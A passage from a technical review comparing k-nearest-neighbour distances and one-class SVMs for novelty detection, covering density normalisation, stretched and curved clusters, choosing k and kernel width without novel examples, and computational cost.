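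Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, changed the order of the steps. The local outlier factor selects the nearest neighbours by raw distance and then adjusts for density. Their method, local density normalisation, adjusts the distance to every reference vector z_i first and then takes the smallest result:

s(x) = min_i D(x, z_i) / m_K(z_i),

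where D is the cosine or Euclidean distance and m_K(z_i) is the mean distance from z_i to its K nearest neighbours in the reference set.

The order of selecting the nearest vector and adjusting the distances matters for an input that is 0.9 from a tight vector and 1.1 from a loose one. Selecting first gives a score of 9, while adjusting first gives 1.1, low enough to accept the input as a plausible member of the loose cluster. The lower score is better if the loose cluster represents a legitimate but rarely recorded condition.

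However, the formula is vulnerable to isolated errors in the reference set. Suppose the set contains a mislabelled vector 5 away from its nearest neighbours, which are in the tight cluster. The novel input beside that cluster is then between about 4.1 and 5.9 from the mislabelled vector. Dividing by 5 gives at most 1.2, so the novel input's score falls from 9 to 1.2 or less. Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue that a random outlier should not be selected, because the distance to the reference vector still counts, but in this example the outlier is selected.

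### Why the density cancels

Wilkinghoff and Tan explain the effect of the normalisation with the approximation for the k-NN distance given earlier. In the same notation, its logarithm is

log r_k(x) ≈ [log k + log U − log n − log ρ(x) − log V] / d(x),

where ρ(x) is the local density, d(x) the local dimension and U the random factor.

Wilkinghoff and Tan then ignore U and divide r_k(x) by the mean distance from x to its K nearest reference vectors. The distance to the j-th neighbour follows the same formula with j in place of k, so all these distances share the factor (nρV)^(−1/d). This factor cancels, which leaves

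log r_k(x) − log m_K(x) ≈ (log k)/d(x) − log[ (1^(1/d(x)) + … + K^(1/d(x))) / K ].

The normalised distance does not depend on the density or size of the reference set, and it depends much less on the local dimension than the raw distance does. With k = 1 and K = 2, it is 0.93 in five dimensions and 0.98 in twenty. The raw distances in the earlier example were 0.25 and 0.71.

The method divides by the neighbour distances of the nearest reference vector, whereas the derivation divides by the input's own. With k = K = 1, the derivation's version would give every input, normal or novel, a score of exactly 1. For a normal input, the nearest reference vector usually lies in a region of similar density and dimension, so the cancellation still roughly holds. For a novel input, the reference vector is close to its own neighbours but far from the input, so the score is high.

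The random factor does not cancel either. With k = 1, it gives the logarithm of the distance a standard deviation of about 1.28/d, or 0.13 in ten dimensions. Dividing by a second random distance adds to this noise.

Wilkinghoff and Tan connect the cancellation to performance through a lower bound:

AUROC ≥ μ² / (μ² + v_normal + v_novel),

where μ is the difference between the mean log scores of novel and normal inputs, and the two v terms are the variances. If half the normal inputs come from the tight cluster and half from the loose one, their mean log scores differ by log 10 = 2.3, and this adds 2.3²/4 = 1.3 to v_normal. Removing the difference raises the bound, provided that μ does not shrink as well.

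### Gains on machine sounds

Researchers developed the normalisation for DCASE, an annual challenge that includes detecting faulty machines by their sound. Since 2022, the training data for each machine has consisted of 990 normal recordings from one operating condition and ten from another. Both conditions are equally common in the test data, and the detector doesn't receive labels showing which condition each recording comes from.

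*Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) tested the normalisation on five DCASE datasets with five networks, using a measure that combines the AUROC with a version restricted to low false-alarm rates. Normalising with K = 2 raised the average from 62.9% for the raw nearest-neighbour distance to 65.9%, and every network improved by 2.2 to 3.8 points. A refinement raises the local spacing to a power chosen so that the scores of the reference vectors vary as little as possible. This increased the average to 66.9%.

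Larger values of K generally made the results worse because the neighbourhood reaches into other clusters, even though averaging over more neighbours should make the estimate of the spacing more stable. In a loose cluster of ten vectors, each has only nine neighbours at distance 1. With K = 64, the other 55 come from the tight cluster, and if they are 10 away, the mean distance rises from 1 to 8.7. Inputs far outside the loose cluster then look normal.

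Wilkinghoff and colleagues therefore sort the distances from each reference vector to its neighbours and stop at a sudden jump, which suggests that the next neighbour belongs to another cluster. With up to 64 neighbours, this scored 66.1%, only 0.2 points more than a fixed K of 2. The gain on top of the refinement was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Jumps between clusters probably explain why a large K fails, but setting K to 2 gives almost all of the benefit.

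Wilkinghoff and Tan compared the raw and normalised distances for 208 combinations of a network and a method of pooling its features over time. Normalisation lowered the variance of the normal scores in every comparison, as the derivation predicts, but it raised the AUROC in only 61% of comparisons on the development tasks and 72% on the evaluation tasks. Their figures imply that the best combination for each development task gained about 1.2 points on average. Normalisation also makes recordings from a different operating condition harder to distinguish from the rest, which is a drawback if the detector is meant to detect such changes.

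### Stretched clusters

A cluster can also be much longer in one direction than in another. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian cluster centred on the origin might have a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The point (10, 0) is then two standard deviations from the centre and fairly ordinary, while (0, 1) is ten standard deviations away and clearly novel. The table gives their scores, with typical values for the distance to the fifth neighbour.

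| Score | Normal input (10, 0) | Novel input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | 10 | 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4 | 100 |
| r₅ with 1,000 reference vectors | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| r₅ with 20 reference vectors | 6.6 | 1.9 |

The Euclidean distance to the centre ranks the inputs wrongly, and the Mahalanobis distance corrects this by dividing by the variance in each direction. The k-NN distance doesn't use the variances, but with 1,000 vectors it still ranks the inputs correctly because the vectors trace the shape of the cluster. With 20 vectors, the normal input is so far from its neighbours along the long axis that it scores as more novel than the input beside the cluster. The Mahalanobis distance needs far less data here because it requires only estimates of a mean and a covariance matrix, but it depends on the cluster being roughly ellipsoidal.

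The number of reference vectors needed to cover a cluster grows quickly with the number of long directions. A thousand vectors can mark a thousand positions along a line, but on a ten-dimensional grid they allow only about two positions per direction, since 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would allow about three. The one-class SVM has the same problem because its RBF kernel is equally wide in all directions. The kernel must be narrow enough for the cluster's short direction, so the reference vectors must be close enough together to leave no gaps along the long ones.

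One remedy is to make the cluster round by dividing the features by their standard deviation in each direction before applying either method. In the example, this moves the inputs to (2, 0) and (0, 10), which puts the novel input about 8 or more from every reference vector, even if there are only 20. The division also magnifies noise in the directions with the least variance, where a small error in the estimated standard deviation matters most.

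Directions with little variance can be important, though the raw Euclidean distance gives them very little influence. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) recomputed the Mahalanobis distance with only some of the directions. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, the error was lowest when the distance used mainly the directions with the least variance. Other networks needed only a few high-variance directions.

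Another option is to change the network. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) keeps the k-NN distance but computes it on features from a network trained with a constraint that favours a smaller subspace. This reduces how many directions the reference vectors must cover, but it requires retraining the classifier.

### Class membership

Neither method uses class labels when it computes a score. An input between the cats and the dogs might have two cat vectors and two dog vectors at distance 0.5 and all others at 1.5 or more. Its fourth-nearest neighbour overall is at 0.5, so r₄ is low and the input looks familiar. Computing r₄ separately within each class and taking the smaller value gives at least 1.5, because each class has only two vectors closer than that. At k = 1 the labels make no difference, since the nearest vector overall is also the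 nearest within its own class.

With k = 50 and 5,000 images per class, as on CIFAR-10, most inputs probably have neighbours from a single class, so labels matter mainly between classes. They could matter more for a one-class SVM with a wide kernel, which may score the empty space between two clusters as more normal than the clusters. Fitting a separate SVM to each class would avoid this error.

Some detectors build the classes into the score. One uses the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the closest class mean. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) instead scores an input by how much it would increase the variety of each class.

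They measure variety with the Vendi Score. For L2-normalised vectors, let ρ_c be the average of hhᵀ over the feature vectors h of class c. The eigenvalues λ_i of ρ_c add up to 1 and show how the vectors divide among perpendicular directions. The version of the score that Pasarkar and Dieng use for classes is 1/Σ_i λ_i², which acts as a count of distinct directions. It equals 1 if all the vectors are identical and 10 if they divide evenly among ten perpendicular directions.

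The novelty of an input for class c, written Δ_c, is the increase in the logarithm of this score when the input joins the class. To save computation, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest eigenvalue λ_c and its direction u_c:

Δ_c(x) = 2 log λ_c − log[ (N_c²λ_c² + 2N_cλ_c a_c + 1) / (N_c + 1)² ],

where N_c is the number of training vectors in the class and a_c = (u_cᵀh(x))² is the squared cosine of the angle between the input and the main direction of the class. They multiply Δ_c by N_c, because adding one vector changes a large class less than a small one. For large classes, the product is close to

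N_c Δ_c(x) ≈ 2(1 − a_c/λ_c).

The average of a_c over the training vectors of a class equals λ_c, so a typical member scores about 0. With λ_c = 0.8, an input with a_c = 0.1 scores about 1.75.

The detector then adds up the scores of the most probable classes, weighting each by the classifier's probability raised to an adjustable power. Let both cats and dogs have λ_c = 0.8, and let the power be 1:

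| Input | Probability of cat, dog | a_c for cat, dog | Class scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0, 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Novel animal | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0, 1.5 | 1.2 |

An optional last step subtracts a global novelty, which compares the input with the main direction of the whole training set in much the same way. If that comparison gives the novel animal 0.2, its final score is 1.0. The step discounts features that make an input unusual for every class. But an input that resembles nothing in the training set is also unusual for every class, so the subtraction can lower the scores of the inputs that should be easiest to detect. Pasarkar and Dieng make the step optional because it does not always help.

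The approximation above shows that Pasarkar and Dieng's method, which they present in terms of diversity, mainly measures the angle to one direction per class. Inputs at the same angle get the same class score, so the method ignores any stretching of the class around that direction. It also uses the classifier's probabilities, which the k-NN distance does not, so a better result could not be attributed to class geometry alone.

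The relative Mahalanobis distance also combines class and global novelty. It takes the distance to the closest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the normal data. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, this lowered the average FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7% on one version of EVA02, a vision transformer, but raised it from 33.8% to 41.4% on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels.

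### Curved surfaces

A Swiss roll is a flat sheet of data rolled into a spiral, with empty gaps between the layers. An input in a gap is not on the sheet but is close to two of its layers. Fang and colleagues cite an example of this kind, from a 2024 paper by Xuhui Li and others, in which the Euclidean k-NN distance cannot separate normal from novel data. They conclude that such distances "fail fundamentally" on non-linear patterns.

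A calculation suggests that the failure depends on the amount of data. It assumes that the layers are 1 apart and nearly flat over short distances, and it compares a normal input on an inner layer with a novel one halfway between two layers, using k = 50.

| Reference vectors per unit of area | r₅₀ on the sheet | r₅₀ in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

With 25 vectors per unit of area, the novel input looks slightly more normal than the normal input because its nearest neighbours come from two layers instead of one. Increasing the density to 100 corrects the ranking, as does keeping it at 25 and using a smaller k. With k = 1, for example, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.11 on the sheet and 0.51 in the gap. The method fails on the Swiss roll when the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour is wide compared with the gap. On a surface with ten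 dimensions instead of two, making that ball small enough could require far more data than anyone has.

The one-class SVM has a similar problem with its kernel width. With equal weights and γ = 1, the total similarity, in relative units, is 1.77 on an inner layer and in the gap beside it, but 1.39 on the outermost layer. The detector would therefore reject normal inputs on the outside of the roll before novel ones in the gaps. With γ = 10, the total is 0.16 in the gaps and about 1.00 on every layer.

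Other detectors try to learn the surface itself. *Distance Learner* (2022) trains a network to predict an input's distance to the surface of each class and flags the input if even the closest surface is too far away. On Swiss-roll data it correctly flagged points far from the roll, while an ordinary classifier assigned every point to a class. Such distant points are an easy case, however, because the k-NN distance would flag them too.

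*Quadric Hypersurface Intersection for Manifold Learning in Feature Space* (2021) fits several quadratic equations to the training features, so that the data lies close to the set of points that satisfy all of them. The distance to this set is hard to compute, so the score is the average distance to the individual surfaces, which can be much smaller. For example, the lines y = 0 and y = 0.1x in a plane meet only at the origin. The point (1, 0.05) is about 1 from the origin but only about 0.05 from each line, so it would score as almost normal.

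It is unclear how strongly the features of real classifiers curve in this way. The kernel PCA detector of Fang and colleagues, which allows for curved structure, outperformed the k-NN distance. This result fits the idea that curvature matters, but the detectors also differ in other ways.

### The case for assuming no shape

Defenders of the k-NN distance can argue that not modelling cluster shape is an advantage. Wilkinghoff and Tan point out that it makes few modelling assumptions, and Pasarkar and Dieng write that it makes no explicit assumptions about the feature space. A detector that assumes ellipsoidal clusters can fail badly when they have another shape, whereas the k-NN distance follows whatever shape the reference vectors form. But it still assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere and in every direction, which fails when clusters differ in density or are stretched.

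The case for nearest-neighbour distance is strongest when there is too little data to estimate a cluster's shape. In the machine-sound tasks, the ten recordings from the rarer condition are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix, but each can still serve as a reference vector. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues report that distance-based detectors have outperformed density-based ones, such as Gaussian mixtures, when conditions change in this way.

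The reply is weaker for image classifiers with plenty of training data. Janiak and colleagues tested 21 vision transformers with ImageNet as the normal data. The table shows the FPR95, averaged over five novel datasets, for four of the networks and for all 21.

| Network | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, L2-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 35.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% |
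| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 55.0% | 56.5% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 40.2% | 33.8% | 34.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 47.7% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Average of all 21 | 42.3% | 40.4% | 37.6% |

The k-NN distance beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on five of the 21 networks. It was 8.5 points better on BEiT v2 and 12 points worse on the ViT. When the Mahalanobis distance was computed on L2-normalised features, it beat the k-NN distance on all 21 networks, by 0.6 to 12.2 points. The Mahalanobis distance's assumption that clusters are ellipsoidal was therefore useful on these networks, even if it was not strictly true. All 21 were transformers, so the result may not hold for convolutional networks.

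Normalisation was not always an improvement, since it made the Mahalanobis distance worse on the ViT and on DINOv2. To study this, Janiak and colleagues replaced it with an adjustable version,

z / ‖z‖^β,

which leaves the features unchanged at β = 0 and normalises them fully at β = 1. The best β varied widely between networks and novel datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences in length.

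Janiak and colleagues looked for an explanation in the local dimension of the normal features, estimated from neighbour distances, and in how steeply the variance within classes falls from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. Networks with a low product of the two tended to have a lower error with the Mahalanobis distance. Within a single network, however, their rule for choosing β usually selects the value that makes this product highest. They note that a pattern across networks need not hold within one, but the reversal makes the product hard to accept as a general explanation. The rule lowered the average FPR95 only from 37.6% to 37.2%.

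## Setting k, ν and the kernel width without examples of novelty

Normal data can be used to measure how often a detector rejects normal inputs, but not how often it accepts novel ones. This is enough to set the threshold, but not to choose k, ν or the kernel width γ directly. Selection rules must therefore substitute for the missing novel inputs, for example with artificial examples or an assumption about where novel inputs lie, with mixed results.

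### What normal data can show

Normal inputs alone cannot show which of two values of k detects novel inputs better, because each value gets its own threshold, set on held-out normal data to accept 95% of normal inputs. The same problem arises even when comparing a detector that scores inputs at random with one that separates normal from novel inputs perfectly. Both accept 95% of normal inputs, although the random detector also accepts 95% of novel inputs and the perfect one accepts none.

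Held-out normal data gives a little more information when a one-class SVM uses its own threshold ρ. With a very narrow kernel, the SVM accepts all the training data but rejects nearly all new normal inputs. Held-out normal data reveals this error, but it can't reveal a boundary that is too wide, because such a boundary accepts normal inputs as readily as a good one does. In the earlier example of two tight clusters, an SVM with a wide kernel accepts the empty space between them, and only an input from that space would reveal the mistake.

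### Stray vectors and rare ones

Both k and ν also control how many stray vectors the detector tolerates in the reference set. Suppose 50,000 reference vectors include 20 nearly identical mislabelled images. A new image of the same kind has an r₁₀ close to zero, so it looks normal with k = 10. Its r₅₀ is the distance to an ordinary training image, so the strays do not make it look normal with k = 50.

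For the one-class SVM, ν = 0.0002 allows at most ten vectors outside the boundary, so it must enclose at least ten of the 20 strays. With ν = 0.01, up to 500 vectors can be outside. The larger ν also lowers the maximum weight of each vector to 0.002, so the strays together hold at most 4% of the total weight.

The same tolerance can exclude rare but legitimate inputs. In the machine-sound data, the rarer operating condition has only ten training recordings. If k is above ten, the k-th neighbour of a new recording from that condition has to come from the other condition. A ν of 1% allows the boundary to exclude all ten. Somebody has to look at the examples to decide whether a small group is an error or a rare kind of normal input, because the scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

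### How far the best settings move

No single value of k suits every dataset. Sun and colleagues chose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They used an earlier validation method by Hendrycks and others, in which noise and distorted or blended images stand in for novel ones.

| Normal data | Reference vectors | Vectors per class | Chosen k | k as a share of all vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
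| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | about 1,300 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

The chosen k varies between datasets, both as a share of the reference set and as a share of a class. It equals 1% of the number of images in a class on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it equals most of a class, so the k-th neighbour of many images probably belongs to a different class.

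Within one dataset, the best k scales with the size of the reference set. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10. The FPR95 was 39.2% with the sample and 38.5% with the full set. The density argument predicts this change in k, because scaling k with the sample keeps the share k/n unchanged. Users can therefore rescale a good k when the reference set changes size, but a new dataset needs a new search for k.

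The kernel width can change much more. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tuned γ and ν on images from a modified version of the video game Minecraft, in which the novel images showed objects from outside the five normal classes. The detector used 4,096 features, each scaled to between 0 and 1, from a convolutional network fine-tuned on the normal classes. The search tried nine values each of γ and ν and picked the pair with the highest AUROC on validation images that included five labelled novel classes.

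With about 7,000 training images, the best settings were ν = 0.8 and γ = 0.00001. With a larger training set, from which the SVM used 10,000 images, the best γ was about 0.0018, 178 times as large. Fine-tuning on the larger set also produced a different network, so some of the change in γ may come from the features.

The smaller γ was the lowest value searched, so an even lower one might have done better. Squared distances between the training vectors cannot exceed 4,096, so all their similarities were at least e^(−0.041), or about 0.96. At that kernel width, the one-class SVM measures little more than the distance to a single centre.

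On test images with other novel objects, the AUROC was 57.7% for the smaller training set and 58.4% for the larger one, only slightly better than chance, even though the search had used labelled novelties. If most settings were about equally poor, the γ that scored best on the validation images may have done so largely by luck.

### Settings chosen on the test set

Some studies avoid the problem by tuning the one-class SVM on the test data. *Hybrid Deep Fault Detection and Isolation* (Arias Chao, Goebel and colleagues, 2020) compared a one-class SVM with neural networks at detecting faults in a simulated aircraft engine. The SVM used ν = 0.001 and γ = 0.1 because these values gave the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the test set, whereas the networks were tuned on validation data. With the most informative inputs, the SVM classified 96.2% of the test points correctly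 and the best network 100%.

This choice favoured the SVM, so the network's lead is more convincing than if both had been tuned equally. But 96.2% is an optimistic estimate of the SVM's performance in practice, where test labels are unavailable. If a study tuned its own method this way and left the rivals at their defaults, the comparison would be very weak evidence that its method was better.

In their 2022 comparison, Sun and colleagues introduced the opposite imbalance by tuning k but not the one-class SVM. Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller describe such practices as a general problem in anomaly detection, where default settings, random choices and limited searches lead to inflated or misleading results.

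### Rules of thumb for the kernel width

The simplest rules calculate γ from the training vectors without fitting a detector. The median heuristic takes three steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of training vectors, or between a random sample of pairs.
2. Find the median distance, l.
3. Set γ = 1/l², so that two vectors at the median distance have a similarity of e^(−1), or 0.37.

The median rule is meant to choose γ so that similarities are neither all close to 1 nor all close to 0, since they would then carry no information. It assumes that the typical distance between two training vectors is also the relevant scale for the boundary. Tian, Liu and colleagues, in *Kernel Choice in One-Class Support Vector Machines for Novelty Detection*, found that the rule drew a reasonable boundary around measurements of wines but failed to separate two artificial clusters. They suggest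 the median fell among the long distances between the clusters.

A calculation for two tight clusters of equal size supports this explanation. Slightly more than half of all pairs have one vector in each cluster, so the median distance is about the distance D between the clusters, and γD² is about 1. This is below the limit of 2.44 derived earlier, so the median heuristic gives too wide a kernel however far apart the clusters are.

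Scikit-learn's default rule, variance scaling, sets γ to 2 divided by the average squared distance between training vectors if every feature has the same mean. If the means differ, γ is smaller and the kernel is wider. The table compares both rules with the width at which cluster centres score as more normal than the empty space between them. The ten tight classes come from the earlier example on the unit sphere.

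| Data | Median heuristic | Variance scaling | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters, γD² | 1 | at most 4 | above 2.44 |
| Ten tight classes, γ | 0.5 | at most 1.1 | above about 1.3 |

Variance scaling can work for two clusters, but both rules give too wide a kernel for the ten classes. The more classes there are, the more the distances between classes dominate any average over all pairs. Real classes are less tidy than these, but the problem should affect any network that separates its classes well.

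Other rules of thumb give very different kernel widths. Scott's rule, from density estimation, sets the kernel's standard deviation to σn^(−1/(m+4)) for n vectors with m features, where σ is the standard deviation of a feature. For 50,000 normalised vectors with 512 features that average about zero, this gives a γ of about 267, while variance scaling gives about 1. The larger γ makes the detector behave much like the nearest-neighbour distance, while the smaller one can make it behave more like the distance to a single centre, and normal data doesn't show which is better.

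### Checks on the fitted boundary

Other rules compare SVMs fitted at several kernel widths. Tax and Müller's consistency check (2004) fixes ν, starts with a wide kernel and narrows it step by step, each time measuring the share of held-out normal inputs that fall outside the boundary. Once this share is clearly above ν, the boundary has begun to follow individual training vectors, and the check selects the last width that passed. With ν = 5% and 1,000 held-out inputs, for example, a margin of two standard errors puts the limit at 6.4%.

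The rule picks the narrowest kernel that still generalises to new normal data. It assumes that a tighter region is better, which is reasonable if novel inputs can appear anywhere. The check works only with the SVM's own threshold. If the threshold is instead set to reject 5% of held-out normal inputs, the rejection rate is the same at every kernel width and can't show which kernels are too narrow.

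*Active Learning of SVDD Hyperparameter Values* (Trittenbach, Böhm and Assent, 2019) reviews many other rules for SVDD, which is equivalent to the one-class SVM with an RBF kernel. One rule picks the width that needs the fewest support vectors on average over several random samples of the data. This favours simple boundaries, so it guards against a kernel that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. Another rule favours a boundary that lies close to vectors at the edge of the data and far from interior ones. Trittenbach and colleagues note that the rules rest on different intuitions, each plausible, and that none comes with a formal guarantee.

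### Artificial outliers

Without real novelties, the user can generate artificial ones. In the basic version, the user scatters points evenly over a region around the training data, fits an SVM for each pair of γ and ν, and picks the pair with the fewest total errors on held-out normal data and the artificial points. The error rate on the artificial points estimates how much of the region the detector accepts.

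Scattering artificial outliers uniformly fails in high dimensions. If the normal data covers half the width of a box in each of 512 directions, it occupies at most 2^(−512) of the box's volume, or about 10^(−154). In practice, no artificial point lands near the data, so even a very loose boundary rejects them all. Later methods therefore find the training vectors at the edge of the data and place the artificial outliers near them. This tests the boundary close to the data, but the result depends on how far out the outliers are. If they are too close, they resemble normal data, and if they are too far away, every setting rejects them.

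### Asking for a few labels

Trittenbach and colleagues replace such assumptions with labels from a person. Their method, LAMA, starts from two normal points and two outliers and then repeats four steps:

1. Copy each label to nearby points. A normal label spreads to the nearest neighbours, but an outlier label spreads only to points that also count the outlier among their own nearest neighbours, because an outlier's neighbours are often normal.
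2. Choose the γ that best makes nearby points with the same label similar and nearby points with different labels dissimilar.
3. For each of up to 100 unlabelled points, work out how much the quality of this fit would change if the point were normal and if it were an outlier, and keep the smaller change.
4. Ask for the label of the point where this smaller change is largest.

After 50 labels, LAMA tries 20 values of SVDD's setting C, which equals 1/(νn), and keeps the one that classifies the labelled points best.

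Trittenbach and colleagues tested LAMA and several rules on 16 datasets, measuring performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. The table gives averages over the datasets. The neighbour-distance rule chooses the γ that makes each point's nearest and farthest neighbours differ most.

| Selection rule | Labels used | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search on the true labels | all | 0.29 |
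| LAMA | 50 | 0.22 |
| LAMA, but with random points labelled | 50 | 0.21 |
| Neighbour-distance rule for γ, labels for C | 50 | 0.18 |
| Neighbour-distance rule for γ, fixed C | none | 0.11 |
| Artificial outliers near the edge | none | 0.07 |

The artificial outliers led to a kappa of exactly zero on 12 of the 16 datasets. A rule that calculates both settings from changes in local density did no better. It gave a kappa of zero on 11 datasets and no valid γ on four.

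Labels helped, but choosing which points to label with LAMA was on average almost no better than choosing them at random. Labels also helped when used only to choose C. The fixed C of 0.05 corresponds to ν = 1% for 2,000 points, but outliers made up as much as 44% of some datasets. At least part of the unlabelled rule's failure therefore comes from C rather than γ.

These tests were of outlier detection, where the training data already contains the outliers, and none of the datasets consisted of neural network features. Even with the best settings, chosen with every label available, SVDD reached a mean kappa of only 0.29, so poor tuning explains only part of its weakness here.

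### Predicting the AUROC from normal data

Wilkinghoff and Tan studied the selection problem for nearest-neighbour detectors of machine faults. They kept k at 1 and chose among ways of producing the feature vectors. Each of the 208 candidates paired one of four pretrained audio networks (OpenL3, BEATs, EAT or Dasheng) with one of 52 methods of pooling a recording's features over time. They drew 174 tasks from the 2022 to 2025 DCASE data.

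Their starting point is the lower bound on the AUROC given earlier, μ² / (μ² + v_normal + v_novel). It follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean. Here the quantity is the log score of a novel input minus that of a normal one, with mean μ above zero and variance V = v_normal + v_novel. This difference is zero or less with probability at most V/(V + μ²), and subtracting that from 1 gives the bound.

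The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so it can be loose. When μ² equals the sum of the variances, it guarantees an AUROC of only 50%, while normally distributed scores would give 84%.

We can estimate only v_normal from normal data. The simplest rule is to pick the candidate with the lowest v_normal, but this ignores how far apart normal and novel scores are. In an invented example, network A's normal and novel scores each have a variance of 0.01, and their means differ by 0.1. For network B, each variance is 0.04 and the means differ by 0.5. The rule picks A, although the bound is 33% for A and 76% for B.

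Wilkinghoff and Tan found the same problem. Among candidates that shared an audio network, the variance followed a clear pattern as the pooling changed, but its scale differed so much between networks that low values from different networks could not be compared.

They measured each rule's regret, which is the AUROC of the best candidate for a task minus that of the candidate the rule selected. Average regret was 7.9 percentage points for random selection and 5.5 for selection by the variance of normal scores. It was 4.4 for a reference method that used labelled faults to find the best candidate on each year's development tasks, then used the same candidate on the evaluation tasks.

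### Pseudo-anomalies

Wilkinghoff and Tan estimated the missing terms μ and v_novel by scoring pseudo-anomalies, vectors that stand in for faulty recordings. They ranked the candidates either by the bound or by the AUROC for separating normal recordings from pseudo-anomalies. The table shows the regret in percentage points, averaged over raw and density-normalised distances.

| Pseudo-anomalies | Bound | AUROC on pseudo-anomalies |
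|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Gaussian fitted to the reference set | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Sections of different recordings joined together | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Features shuffled between recordings | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Recordings of other machine types | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Recordings with other machine settings | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Mixture of shuffled features and real recordings | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Useful pseudo-anomalies are neither too easy nor too hard to detect. Random noise is so far from the reference set that nearly every candidate separated it perfectly, and the AUROC could therefore barely distinguish the candidates. The bound still can, because it depends on the size of the separation. Joined recordings are too hard to detect because they are very similar to normal ones. With density-normalised distances, their mean score was no higher than that of normal recordings in about 30% of cases, and selection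 with them was worse than random.

Real recordings from other machines or settings worked well, but they require labels that describe each recording. Wilkinghoff and Tan therefore recommend shuffled features as the default. Each artificial vector takes every feature from a reference vector separately chosen at random, so each feature keeps realistic values but the relationships between features disappear. On the evaluation tasks with density-normalised distances, this method had a regret of 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the reference method that used labelled faults. With raw distances, its regret was higher than that of the reference method, at 5.2 points compared with 4.5.

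The predictions are still weak. With shuffled features, the bound ordered a pair of candidates correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule is useful mainly because the candidates differed so much that avoiding bad ones gained several points.

The bound was also a poor guide to whether raw or normalised distances were better for a given candidate. On the evaluation tasks, choosing by the bound was right 66% of the time, while always choosing normalised distances was right 72% of the time. One likely reason is that the bound, unlike the AUROC, depends on the spread of the scores, which changes with the scoring method. The bound is therefore unlikely to be reliable for choosing between r_k and the one-class SVM. It might still help in choosing k or γ within one method, but Wilkinghoff and Tan did not test this.

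### AutoUAD and direct optimisation

In *AutoUAD*, Dai and Fan (2025) address the more general problem of tuning any anomaly detector without labelled anomalies. Their normalised pseudo discrepancy (NPD) compares a detector's scores on held-out training data with its scores on random points from a Gaussian. They also introduce two measures that use no artificial points, the relative-top-median and the expected-anomaly-gap. An optimiser searches for the settings that give the best value of the chosen measure, and Dai and Fan report that this was effective on 38 datasets.

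The NPD divides μ² by twice the sum of the two variances. In this notation, the lower bound equals

2·NPD / (2·NPD + 1),

which rises whenever the NPD rises. If both use the same pseudo-anomalies, they therefore rank candidates identically, and the methods differ in practice only in the pseudo-anomalies. In Wilkinghoff and Tan's test, the Gaussian points were no better than the variance of normal scores alone, and shuffled features had 0.7 points less regret. However, Wilkinghoff and Tan shuffled the features before pooling them over time and fitted the Gaussian afterwards, so the difference may not come from the shuffling alone. They also chose among networks for machine sounds, while Dai and Fan designed the NPD to tune the settings of many kinds of detector.

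*HPOD* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2024) instead learns which settings worked on labelled benchmark datasets, and uses these results to choose settings for a new dataset without labels. This assumes that the new dataset resembles some of the benchmarks. The table above shows how much the best k can change, even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

In a follow-up, *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds*, Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026) adjust a detector's continuous settings to maximise the bound, rather than comparing a fixed list of candidates. They optimised a rescaling of the pseudo-anomalies' scores and the weights for combining several detectors. This gave significantly better results than selecting from a list and depended less on the type of pseudo-anomaly. The same approach could in principle tune γ, which is continuous, but not k, which must be a whole number. However, it could fit γ closely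 to the pseudo-anomalies, and normal data would not show whether real novelties resemble them.

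## The cost of fitting, storing and searching

The k-NN distance needs no fitting, but it requires storing every training vector and comparing each new input with all of them. The one-class SVM is slow to fit. With an RBF kernel, it is much quicker than a neighbour search at test time only if few training vectors become support vectors. The time and memory required are manageable for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images but a serious problem for ImageNet's 1,281,167, unless the user works with a sample or an approximation.

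### Fitting a one-class SVM

The SVM's optimisation problem contains a kernel value for every pair of training vectors. A general solver, which works on all the weights at once, takes time of order n³ for n training vectors, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. It also needs the full table of kernel values, called the kernel matrix. At four bytes per entry, this matrix takes 10 GB for CIFAR-10, about a hundred times as much as the feature vectors, and 6.6 TB for ImageNet.

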